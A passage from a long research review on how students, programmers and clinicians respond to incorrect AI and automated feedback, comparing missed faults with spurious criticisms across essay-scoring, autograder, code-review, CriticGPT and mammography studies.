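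The kind of error explains much of that contrast. A missed fault gives students nothing to adopt, so they made the 15 repairs despite a tick. Comparing responses to invalid and valid criticisms is more informative. PyrEval reported 105 missing ideas, and students acted on about 80 of them. Subtracting the invalid criticisms shows that students acted on about 58 of the 81 valid ones, or 72%, compared with 92% of the invalid ones. That gives a d′ of roughly −0.8, which is worse than guessing.

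The students probably did not prefer false criticism. They could easily write more about an idea they had already included, but may not have known one they had left out. There were only 24 spurious criticisms, so some of the gap may also be due to chance. Still, these figures give no evidence that students could tell a false criticism from a true one. The confidence column did not prevent this, but every student had it, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

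The 22 of 24 figure measures adoption. Dey and colleagues did not score the essays for quality, and a student who explains an idea a second time may do the essay no harm, or may even make the idea clearer. The researchers mention an earlier study of theirs in which revised essays contained significantly more of the science ideas, although about a quarter of the program's verdicts were wrong. That result is an average, so some essays could still have gotten worse.

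In this classroom, the missed faults were probably the greater loss. The 60 first drafts lacked 148 ideas, but PyrEval marked 67 of them as present. If students had fixed these as often as they fixed the faults it did report, they would have made about 33 more fixes, or one for every two essays. This estimate is rough because students may have half expressed some of the 67 ideas, and those may be easier or harder to fix than ideas that were absent altogether.

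The study also tested for an effect on learning by giving students an 11-point physics test before and after the unit. Among the 34 students with complete data, those who left uncorrected more of the faults that the feedback had missed scored slightly lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The sample was too small to show harm or rule it out.

### Wrong marks on programming answers

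Stronger evidence on learning comes from an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois, where students read a few lines of Python and describe in plain English what the code does. An automatic grader marks each description right or wrong. It was about 87% accurate, similar to the course's teaching assistants. It also shows model answers whatever the mark, so students whose work is marked incorrectly still see correct information alongside the mark.

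Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied how incorrect marks affect students' later answers. They used a quasi-experiment because a student can experience a missed fault only after writing a wrong answer, and researchers cannot assign her to write one. They had every answer to two problems marked right and every answer to two others marked wrong, while the ordinary grader handled the rest. They compared wrong answers marked right with wrong answers marked wrong, and correct answers marked wrong with correct answers marked right. They adjusted for the student, the problem, its place in the sequence, the student's confidence and her expected grade.

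Everyone then answered slightly altered versions of the same problems without feedback. Most of the alterations reversed an operator, for example changing "less than" to "greater than". Of the 65 participants in the analysis, 29 explained their thinking as they worked through the problems in a video interview, and 36 worked alone in an online survey. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer on the altered version.

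| First answer | Setting | After a correct mark | After an incorrect mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Interview | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Wrong | Survey | 37.2% | 16.3% |
| Correct | Interview | 67.1% | 61.7% (no significant difference) |
| Correct | Survey | 67.0% | 36.3% |

These estimates depend on how well the adjustment accounts for differences between students. If students who wrote wrong answers on the "always right" problems differed in some unmeasured way, part of the estimated effect is due to that difference.

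Faults that the grader missed did harm mainly because students missed them too. Interviewees recognised their wrong answer as wrong about 73% of the time when the grader marked it wrong, but 37% of the time when the grader marked it right. In the survey, the figures were 75% and 20%. Students spent less time on the feedback after a favourable mark, with a median of about 7 seconds in the survey. Students who spent equally long on the feedback were still less likely to admit a mistake if the grader had marked them right, so haste does not fully explain the difference. Many interviewees read the model answers, declared their own wrong answer "similar" and moved on. Students who did spot the error were more likely to get an altered version of the question right. Of the 91 wrong answers that followed a fault the grader missed, 55 repeated the original mistake or added new ones.

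Survey participants whose correct answers were marked wrong did much worse on the altered version. Yet in 22 of the 23 cases across both settings where a student then answered incorrectly, the new answer showed that the student understood the Python code. The mistakes were in the wording. One interviewee, trying to work out why a correct answer had been marked wrong, wrongly concluded that there was no need to write "from list x". The course required that precision, and the student lost the mark on the next version for leaving it out.

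Li and colleagues suggest that interviewees escaped this harm because they had to explain aloud why they thought their answers were right or wrong. That is plausible, but the survey result comes from only 19 cases. The researchers also did not assign students to the two settings at random, so those who volunteered for an 80-minute interview may differ from those who filled in a survey.

#### Stronger students

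In the survey, strong students' ability clearly did not protect them from the effects of missed faults. Missed faults lowered the chance of a later correct answer from 45% to 19% among students who expected an A, and from 24% to 11% among those who expected a B or C. The stronger students' chance fell by twice as many percentage points, but it started higher, and both groups lost a little over half in proportion. The larger drop is therefore not good evidence that strong students are more vulnerable.

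Stronger students were slightly worse at noticing faults the grader had missed (18% against 28% in the survey), perhaps because they were more confident in their answers and so had more reason to believe a favourable mark. One weaker student, who answered every question wrongly, admitted in an interview to not knowing enough to judge the grader and so agreed with it by default. Even when that student accepted that an answer was wrong, the model answers did not help much.

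#### Which error to reduce

A stricter grader passes fewer wrong answers but also fails more correct ones. Li and colleagues advise reducing the number of wrong answers that pass when the goal is for students to master the material. The course's instructors had leaned toward leniency, because students' annoyance at having correct answers marked wrong was much easier to see.

The advice to tolerate spurious criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the size of the effects. In the survey, which was closer to ordinary homework, a spurious criticism lowered performance by about 31 percentage points and a missed fault by about 21. The argument for the advice is that spurious criticism mostly damaged wording, whereas missed faults left misunderstandings of the code in place. That argument is much weaker in a writing course, where wording is a large part of what students learn.

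### Mathematics feedback that was always wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, assigned errors at random by varying the explanations that learners received. They gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. One group received language-model feedback with no errors, a second received feedback with errors in half the items, a third received feedback with errors in every item, and a fourth received no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson, so the study measured learning, not how they revised a draft.

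Learners whose feedback was always wrong and learners whose feedback was always right both improved significantly, and both improved more than learners who had no feedback. The researchers suggest that learners given wrong feedback noticed the errors, so they spent longer on the feedback and thought harder. Some of the data fit this explanation. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those whose feedback was always wrong spent more time on the task than those without feedback.

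Other results from the same experiment don't fit this explanation well. Learners who knew more mathematics at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to the gains. If noticing errors produces the learning, these learners should have gained more from the faulty feedback, unless they had less left to learn. The researchers also report no significant improvement in the group whose feedback was wrong half the time, which is hard to explain. Such feedback may be the hardest to use, because a learner can neither trust it nor dismiss it. The result could also be chance, with about 63 people in each group. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were more confused than those without feedback, so they may have spent some of their extra time trying to make sense of the errors.

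The evidence on how useful learners found the feedback is also inconclusive, because the published extended abstract contradicts itself. It states that the group with constant errors found the feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but a few sentences later it states that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The study is therefore not a reliable source to cite for either claim.

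A simpler explanation is that incorrect feedback can contain much that is correct. *Math Education with Large Language Models*, by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, reports an experiment in which some learners saw explanations with arithmetic errors and incorrect final answers. These learners learned more than people who saw only the correct answer, though less than people who saw correct explanations. A worked solution with the right equation and a multiplication error still shows how to set up the equation. If many of the errors in Steinbach's experiment were of this kind, learners could have benefited from the correct steps without noticing the errors.

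Warning students that an AI tutor can make mistakes does not, by itself, seem to make them work more carefully. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) had seventh-graders in Tokyo practise equations with help from a cartoon fox. Some saw a message that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the others saw a message to read its guidance carefully. Students who saw the warning surprisingly asked for more hints (1.09 per step against 0.75), but they did not spend significantly longer on each step or make significantly fewer errors. The fox made no mistakes in either version, so the experiment tests how students act when they expect mistakes, not how they act when they find one.

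The results are much worse when learners cannot find the errors. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning science and technology topics online with a chatbot that sometimes stated false facts. Most participants struggled to detect the errors, even with reading materials and internet access, and undetected errors harmed their learning and their confidence in their own ability. The design was again quasi-experimental. The result may differ from Steinbach's because a learner can check a wrong step in algebra by reworking the problem, but to check a false fact she has to suspect it and then look it up. Teachers should therefore be cautious about extending the mathematics result to history, biology, or any other subject in which students have to take the feedback partly on trust.

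### Students who argue back

University students revising their own prose look much more sceptical than the eighth-graders. *L2 students' barriers in engaging with form and content-focused AI-generated feedback* (Ziqi, Xinhua and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 computer science students in Macao, nearly all of them writing in a second language. The students wrote a 250-word essay on whether AI will replace human workers, asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 for comments, and pasted each comment into a table beside their response to it. They accepted 62% of the 357 comments, argued against 22% and ignored 16%. They accepted comments on grammar and vocabulary more often (68%) than comments on arguments and evidence (59%).

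Some students' refusals to follow the feedback were clearly sound. ChatGPT advised one student to avoid technical jargon, and the student replied that the essay contained none. Other refusals had little to do with whether the comment was right. One student agreed that a point needed more detail but left it alone because the essay would have gone over the word limit. The most common complaint about inconvenience was that the feedback contained too many suggestions at once. Of the complaints that the feedback was useless, two thirds were that ChatGPT had misread what the student meant, and only about a tenth concerned mistakes that did not exist or had no bearing on the essay.

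This evidence shows that students do not accept every comment. It doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones, because the researchers did not code which comments were valid. If a quarter of the comments were invalid, students who rejected all of those and accepted 83% of the valid ones would have an overall acceptance rate of 62%. Students would have the same overall rate if they accepted 92% of the invalid comments, as the eighth-graders did, and only 52% of the valid ones.

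*Navigating AI feedback in translation training* (Chen and Lou, 2026) has the same problem. It reports that 78 translation students accepted an average of 68.2% of ChatGPT's suggestions, and that no student accepted or rejected all of them. The pattern of rejections is at least encouraging. Students accepted the most suggestions on technical and news texts and the fewest on literary and tourism texts, where translation depends more on culture and style. More proficient students were more critical than less proficient ones at the same level of study. After rejecting a suggestion, students often did further work, such as checking an outside source or trying another wording. This gives some support to the idea that spotting bad feedback makes people think harder, although students who are already working hard may also be the ones who reject more.

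The best evidence that students can favor accurate feedback over inaccurate feedback comes from Bai and Hu's 2017 study of Pigai, a Chinese program that comments on English essays. They collected 210 drafts from 30 undergraduates and compared the accuracy of the program's suggestions with how the students responded to them. Yan (2024), in *Comparing individual vs. collaborative processing of ChatGPT-generated feedback*, cites their figure for the program's correction accuracy as 50%, so these students faced about as much bad advice as the participants in Tao's experiment, but from a real tool. The program was more accurate on some kinds of error than on others, and the students accepted more of its suggestions where it was more accurate. Their answers in surveys and interviews also showed that they knew its strengths and weaknesses. Unlike most researchers, Bai and Hu also classified the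 resulting revisions as good, neutral or bad.

Even so, knowing where a tool is generally reliable is a different skill from judging a single suggestion. Suppose a program makes 100 suggestions about spelling, of which 80 are valid, and 100 about word combinations, of which 20 are valid. A student who accepts every spelling suggestion and rejects all the others will have accepted 80% of the valid suggestions and 20% of the invalid ones. Her d′ is about 1.7, far higher than that of Tao's students, even though she hasn't evaluated any individual suggestion. This strategy works well with a familiar tool, but it fails when the tool changes or when its errors no longer fall into categories that a student can recognise.

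### Why the eighth-graders were different

The most obvious difference between the eighth-graders and these university students is knowledge. The eighth-graders were writing about physics they were still learning, so an orange question mark beside "energy" could easily mean that they had explained it badly. The students in Macao had already discussed AI and jobs in a compulsory course. They may have been weak judges of English grammar, but they knew enough to dispute comments about their arguments, which were the comments they disputed most. Working on one's own draft is not enough protection, since Tao's students did so too and still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

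The form of the feedback probably mattered as well. PyrEval reported that an idea was missing from the essay without giving a reason or pointing to a sentence, so students who disagreed had nothing specific to dispute. ChatGPT's comments were often vague too, but many made a claim about the text that the writer could check. The Macao study also required students to respond in writing to every comment, and its instructions encouraged them to challenge ChatGPT when they disagreed. That alone could have led students to reject more comments than they would at home, where they might have a deadline and a button that accepts every suggestion.

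Finally, the eighth-graders had less reason to refuse. Adding a sentence about an idea that is already in the essay takes a minute and rarely does any harm. Ignoring the chart meant resubmitting the essay to the same program and probably getting the same question mark again. A student who is fairly sure she has covered the idea may still sensibly restate it, because she has to satisfy the program. If so, the students acted on 22 of 24 spurious criticisms partly out of compliance, and not only because of poor judgement. A teacher could distinguish the two by asking students, before they revise, whether they think each criticism is true. She could also tell them in advance that someone other than the program will assess the revised essays.

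## What happens when programmers receive incorrect feedback

Programmers can often check a suggestion by running the code, whereas the eighth-graders had only a chart of ticks and question marks to go by. That should make wrong feedback less dangerous, but only for faults that show up when the program runs.

### How often code feedback is wrong

Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, measured how often a model's suggestion breaks code that already works. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether short Python functions were correct and to rewrite any that weren't. They then ran the results against unit tests, which check that a function returns the right output for chosen inputs. In the worst result, Gemini broke 24.8% of the 164 correct reference solutions in HumanEval when the prompt didn't explain what the function was for.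 With an explanation, Gemini broke 12.4% and GPT-4o broke 10.0%.

Even with an explanation, GPT-4o judged about 58% of the correct solutions to be incorrect, but roughly five in six of these false criticisms came with a rewrite that still worked. Gemini criticised far fewer correct solutions (33%) but broke more of them. Which model a team should prefer depends on whether the team counts false criticisms or broken programs.

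Cihan and colleagues also tested the models on 492 functions that AI tools had written in early 2023, about half of them faulty. GPT-4o repaired 67.8% of the faulty functions (α) and broke 10.4% of the correct ones (β). By the break-even formula, α/(α + β), accepting every change would help as long as fewer than about 87% of the functions were correct beforehand. Code that a competent developer has already tested could easily exceed that share. The thresholds were much lower for the small models that Wang-Lin and colleagues tested.

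Jin and Chen found on HumanEval that longer prompts can make over-criticism worse. On MBPP, a larger set of basic Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 451 when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The number of buggy programs it passed fell from 19 to nearly zero, so it wrongly rejected at least 14 more correct programs for each additional buggy one it caught. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest model they tested, changed less, rejecting 26.2% of the correct HumanEval solutions when asked only for a verdict and 36.0% with the longest prompt. However, asking Mistral Small for an explanation but no fix made it reject fewer correct programs on all three sets of tasks.

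The evidence on 2026 models is mostly about missed faults. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 real code changes, each containing a bug that developers had confirmed, and had AI agents review them. An agent succeeded if the bug appeared among its top five comments. On open-source projects, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Scores were considerably lower on a company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. But an agent's other comments did not affect its score, so reporting four imaginary bugs alongside the real one carried no penalty. The results therefore don't show whether false alarms have become rarer too.

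### Beginners and faulty test cases

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) covers 215 students in a Python course in autumn 2025. Its dataset, PROGFEED, contains 6,693 submissions to 43 problems. When a student's program failed the instructors' tests, the student received, at random, a short hint from GPT-4o-mini, a test case from the same model, or no AI feedback.

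A test case is an input together with the output that the program should return for it. The model was supposed to supply one that the student's program would fail. Suppose her summing function has `range(1, n)` and so returns 10 for n = 5. The test case could then fall into any of three groups:

| AI-generated test case | What happens | Share in PROGFEED |
|---|---|---|
| n = 5 should give 15 | Her program fails and a correct one passes, so the test exposes the bug | 66% |
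| n = 5 should give 14 | Her program fails, but so does a correct one | 24% |
| n = 0 should give 0 | Her program passes, so the test reveals nothing | 10% |

A test case that expects a wrong answer is particularly harmful because only a wrong program can pass it. In Heickal and Lan's study, submissions that received valid test cases from GPT-4o-mini had the highest average pass rates, and those that received the other two kinds had substantially lower ones. Overall, the test cases made no clear difference to whether students eventually solved a problem, and students who received them tended to need slightly more attempts than those without AI feedback. The invalid test cases may not have caused the lower pass rates, since GPT-4o-mini probably makes more mistakes on hard problems, where students do worse anyway. Heickal and Lan don't report whether students changed their programs to satisfy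 a wrong test. Unlike the students in Li and Hsu's autograder study, these students got reliable verdicts from the instructors' tests after every submission, so they could see when a change had not worked. Even valid test cases did not reduce the number of further submissions, and Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners lack the debugging skills to use a counterexample.

The hints seem much more reliable: in a sample of 442, 92.5% were labelled helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. But another language model, GPT-4.1, did the labelling, whereas the researchers checked the test cases by running them. Hints are also easier to get right, because the model can point to the loop without working out what the answer should be. And because students received hints only after their programs had failed, the model always had a real fault to find and never had to assess a correct program, which is where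 GPT-4o and Gemini did so badly.

Students who received hints had 2.33 times the odds of eventually solving a problem compared with students who received no AI feedback. If 80% would have succeeded without hints, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 90% succeeding with them, so the paper's description of these students as "more than twice as likely" to succeed is incorrect. On the next submission, 34.5% improved after a hint and 31.4% without AI feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heickal and Lan treat all these results as associations because only failing submissions triggered feedback.

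### What professional reviewers keep and what they overlook

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's code and comments on it before it becomes part of the shared program. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 such reviews on short Java and Python programs containing planted faults. The developers started a third of the reviews with only the code. They started another third with a GPT-4 review that they could edit, cut or add to. They started the rest with a complete list of the planted faults, which the researchers had written but presented as AI output.

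| Starting point | Issues in the final review (mean) | Planted faults found (typical review) | Different lines commented on (all reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| Complete list of planted faults | 9.6 | 100% | 407 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that GPT-4 reported. This could reflect overreliance, or good judgement if most of the feedback was valid. The developers who received the complete list correctly kept nearly all of it. Tufano and colleagues did not classify GPT-4's comments as valid or invalid, so, as with the students in Macao, the overall rate cannot show whether developers kept the right ones.

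Keeping a comment also takes the reviewer very little effort, because the colleague who wrote the code has to deal with it. Many of GPT-4's comments were minor, such as advice to explain conditions that were already fairly clear. On a three-point severity scale, two outside developers rated the issues GPT-4 added at 1.6 on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults.

The faults that developers overlooked are better evidence of overreliance. GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted faults on average. One of the faults they missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. Developers without AI found about half of the faults. If the assisted developers had been equally good at finding the faults that GPT-4 missed, they would have found about 71% in total (42% plus half of the remaining 58%). They found only 50%. The 71% estimate may be too high, because faults that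 GPT-4 missed may also be harder for people to find. But the assisted developers also kept mostly to the lines that GPT-4 had pointed to, which suggests that they searched less elsewhere.

The experiment was too small to rule out that GPT-4's review changed developers' odds of finding a planted fault. Given the published standard error, the review could have roughly halved or doubled those odds. The review did not save a measurable amount of time or make developers more confident.

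Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has written her own. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach tried at WirelessCar, a car-software company. Partly because of Tufano's results, the researchers designed an assistant that responds only when the developer asks it a question. Ten developers tried both this version and one that gave its review first. They generally preferred getting the review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where they are probably least able to notice what the review leaves out.

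### Adoption on real projects

On real projects, researchers can see whether developers changed their code after a comment, but they rarely know whether the comment was right. Adoption rates vary widely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code edits suggested by AI agents and 56.5% of those suggested by people. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers at Beko, a home-appliance company, marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as "resolved", meaning that they had implemented the suggestion. The Beko developers had to label every comment, and they complained of faulty reviews and unnecessary corrections.

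Some of the low adoption in open-source projects reflects good judgement. Of the 383 unadopted AI suggestions that Zhong and colleagues examined, 28.7% were incorrect and 16.4% were unnecessary or addressed something already handled. In 24.0% of cases, developers fixed the problem in a different way, so the criticism may have been valid even though they rejected the suggested fix. However, the sample included only conversations in which somebody had replied to the AI. Most comments by AI agents got no reply, and developers may have ignored those without judging them. Zhong and colleagues also did not check whether the adopted suggestions were correct, so the study provides neither an invalid acceptance rate nor the data needed to calculate d′.

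Some companies nevertheless treat adoption as proof of quality. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes the company's own review bot and defines "precision" as the share of the bot's suggestions that end up in the code. A developer who adopts a wrong suggestion therefore raises the bot's score, and the bot would appear to improve if developers became less careful.

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower, and 56% said they dismissed or flagged inaccurate AI comments. They had useful strategies for the other severe problems they reported, such as imprecise comments, but none for overreliance.

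### CriticGPT and later tools for evaluators

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to help the people who judge model-written code for AI laboratories. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code so that they would know which faults a critique should mention. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other critiques of the same code could then be scored on whether they caught that bug. This method measures missed bugs well, but it is less useful for measuring spurious criticism, because a contractor still had to decide whether any other problem a critique reported was real.

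Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented faults and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by having the model write up to 28 candidate critiques and selecting the one with the highest value of

r + λk

Here r is a score from a model trained to predict which critiques people would rate highly, k is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much each extra passage counts. Raising λ favours longer critiques, which point out more real problems but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help evaluators most, because testing each one would have required a separate run of the whole training process.

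In another test, contractors received CriticGPT's critique already filled in and edited it into their own. They often deleted comments and often left them as they were, but were less likely to add new ones. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone but contained more invented faults and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own. So the contractors removed some of the bad criticisms but kept others, even though they could run the code, typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique, and had no colleague waiting for it.

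The contractors edited critiques, not code, so the experiment cannot show whether invalid criticism made any program worse. If an invented bug survived their editing, a correct answer could receive an unfairly low rating. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors of this kind could harm the model trained on those ratings.

Another of their results may be partly due to overreliance. They ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater saw its critique, and in 24% of these cases the second rater agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. CriticGPT may well have found real problems that people had overlooked. But the raters who saw critiques were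 given only answers it had flagged, and it may have persuaded some of them of problems that weren't there. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. It was based on GPT-4 and reviewed short pieces of code without access to the rest of a project. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI later built into its Codex models. It can search the whole project and run code, and both abilities together led it to catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. OpenAI also chose to let the reviewer miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. The aim was to report findings for which this value is high:

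P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This adds the effort of checking feedback to the calculation of when it is worthwhile, but has no separate term for the chance that the developer accepts a false alarm.

OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance "a serious risk" because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. They also report that fewer approved changes have needed bug fixes later, but they give no figures or comparison group. Because OpenAI is reporting on its own product, independent measurements would be more convincing.

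Another approach is to filter out bad criticism before a person sees it. *OpenCodeReview* passes each comment to a second model that tries to refute it. The second model is given only the changed code, not the first model's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. In the best case, the full system scored 25.1% for agreement with expert-verified comments, compared with 11.6% for an ordinary coding agent using the same underlying model. The system differs from the agent in other ways too, so the filter may account for only part of the gain.

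### What running the code can settle

Every rewrite by GPT-4o and Gemini that the researchers counted as harmful failed a unit test. A programmer with those tests could have rejected all of these rewrites without understanding why they were wrong. Tests are therefore a very strong protection when they already exist, cover the behaviour in question and have correct expected answers.

The expected answers in tests must come from a reliable source. A student who runs her summing function and sees 10 can't tell that the result is wrong unless she knows the answer should be 15. About a quarter of the test cases in PROGFEED had wrong expected answers or were otherwise impossible for a correct program to pass. If a programmer gets both the criticism and the test from the same model, the two may agree because they share the same misunderstanding.

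Passing the tests is also much weaker evidence than failing them. GPT-4o proposed rewriting 58% of the correct HumanEval solutions but broke only 10%, so nearly half of the solutions got a needless rewrite that passed every test. Such rewrites can still add clutter. In the open-source projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, adopted AI suggestions added more lines on average than adopted human suggestions (0.24 against 0.09) and slightly increased the complexity of the code, while human suggestions slightly reduced it. These differences are small, and extra lines are sometimes useful, such as when they handle a real error, but a test suite would not detect the differences either way.

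How much a run can settle depends on the fault that the feedback alleges.

| Alleged fault | What running the code can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Whether the output is right for the inputs tried | Other inputs |
| Slowness | How long the program takes on realistic data | Whether the speed matters enough to complicate the code |
| Security hole | Whether a particular attack works | Attacks that nobody has tried |
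| Poor design or readability | Whether the program still works after the change | Whether the change is an improvement |

A good criticism of a program's security can lead to a test that programmers might otherwise miss. ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's path began with that name. Ordinary tests would pass, since the program accepts "/safedir/notes.txt" and rejects "/home/notes.txt". CriticGPT generated a warning that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can confirm this by asking for "/safedir-private/notes.txt", which the program wrongly accepts. If she can't find an attack that works, though, a security warning may still be correct.

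When feedback concerns design or readability, programmers are in much the same position as essay writers, because tests often can't show whether it is right. The developers in Tufano's study had working tests for every program, but most of the planted faults, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation or needlessly complicated structure, didn't affect the output. Even experts may not agree on what is worth fixing. The two who rated severity in that study agreed only modestly beyond chance (a weighted kappa of 0.315).

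There is less evidence on how often programmers run the code before accepting a suggestion. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research in which people judged code by how readable or plausible it looked, or by whether it passed tests, instead of whether it was correct. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 executed code in only 9.7% of its steps, and some agents were misled by comments in the code. A team can reduce the burden on its developers by requiring the AI reviewer to attach a failing test to any claim that the program gives a wrong result, and by checking the test's expected answer against the specification.

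## What happens when professionals revise their judgement on incorrect advice

In experiments, wrong advice has made even radiologists with many years of practice less accurate. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a mammogram can look at the image again but can't tell from it for certain who is right, whereas a programmer who doubts a suggestion can often run the code.

### A first answer as a draft

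In some studies, a professional records a judgement, sees advice, and then records a second judgement. These studies are the closest professional parallel to revising a draft, with the first judgement as the draft, the advice as a suggestion, and the second judgement as the revised work. Researchers who have both judgements can directly count how often professionals changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one.

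Revising a diagnosis is only partly like revising a draft. Feedback on a draft normally suggests a change, but AI advice on a diagnosis may match the doctor's own judgement. If both are wrong, the doctor has nothing to adopt and may become more confident in her mistake. An essay writer also knows what she meant to say, while a doctor has no such private knowledge of what is wrong with a patient.

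Most experiments also give the doctor all the information at once. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic help from language models comes from written cases or structured tasks. In a consultation, the doctor is still asking questions when the advice arrives. Wrong advice at that stage could change what she asks, and there would be no first answer to compare with her final one.

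Several of the best-known studies have no first answer either, which makes their figures easy to misread.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard labels that help doctors decide on a patient's next step. With each image, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which built the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

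| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiology society that published the study, describes the last row as a fall from 82% to 45.5%. The 82% is the radiologists' accuracy when the AI suggested the correct answer, though a reader could easily take it for their accuracy without AI. The gap between the columns therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right on their own, each effect accounts for about half of their gap.

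The figures are more informative about whether radiologists could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If every wrong rating under wrong advice copied the suggestion, the inexperienced radiologists followed 80.2% of the wrong suggestions and 79.7% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of zero. Some of their wrong ratings were probably their own, so their true d′ should be somewhat higher. The same assumption gives a d′ of about 0.8 for the very experienced group. Because there are no first answers to compare against, these figures also include cases where radiologists would have given the suggested rating without advice.

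The kind of error also mattered. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists were significantly more biased towards it than either of the other groups. This bias could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

Losses in a screening clinic are likely to be smaller. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. If the inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong in 1 of 20 cases, they would rate about 77% of mammograms correctly, compared with 62% at the experiment's error rate. But they might check the AI's advice even less if they rarely saw it make a mistake.

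Evidence from real screening is much more favourable. The same review describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. In an interim analysis, the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. The trial shows that a good system can help on balance, but not what happened to the women whose scans the AI misread.

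In a small eye-tracking study included in the review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Unlike Dratsch's experiment, this study has a proper baseline, so the 32-point drop directly estimates the harm. The researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a clinic would see. The result resembles that of the professional code reviewers who kept mostly to the lines GPT-4 had pointed to.

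Scoring doctors only on the category they choose can also hide harm, because they can choose the right one and still follow wrong advice when managing the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors in specialist training) read breast images alongside a language model's estimate of risk, which was sometimes wrong. When the estimate was wrong but residents still picked the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. They picked the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

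### Useful and harmful switches on a chest-pain case

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) recorded physicians' first answers as well as their final ones. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble and answered four multiple-choice questions about what to do. After each question, they got advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. For two questions, everyone saw the same prepared response, and for the other two, they could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

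Half of the physicians saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. Physicians were willing to change their decisions, and on average the changes improved accuracy.

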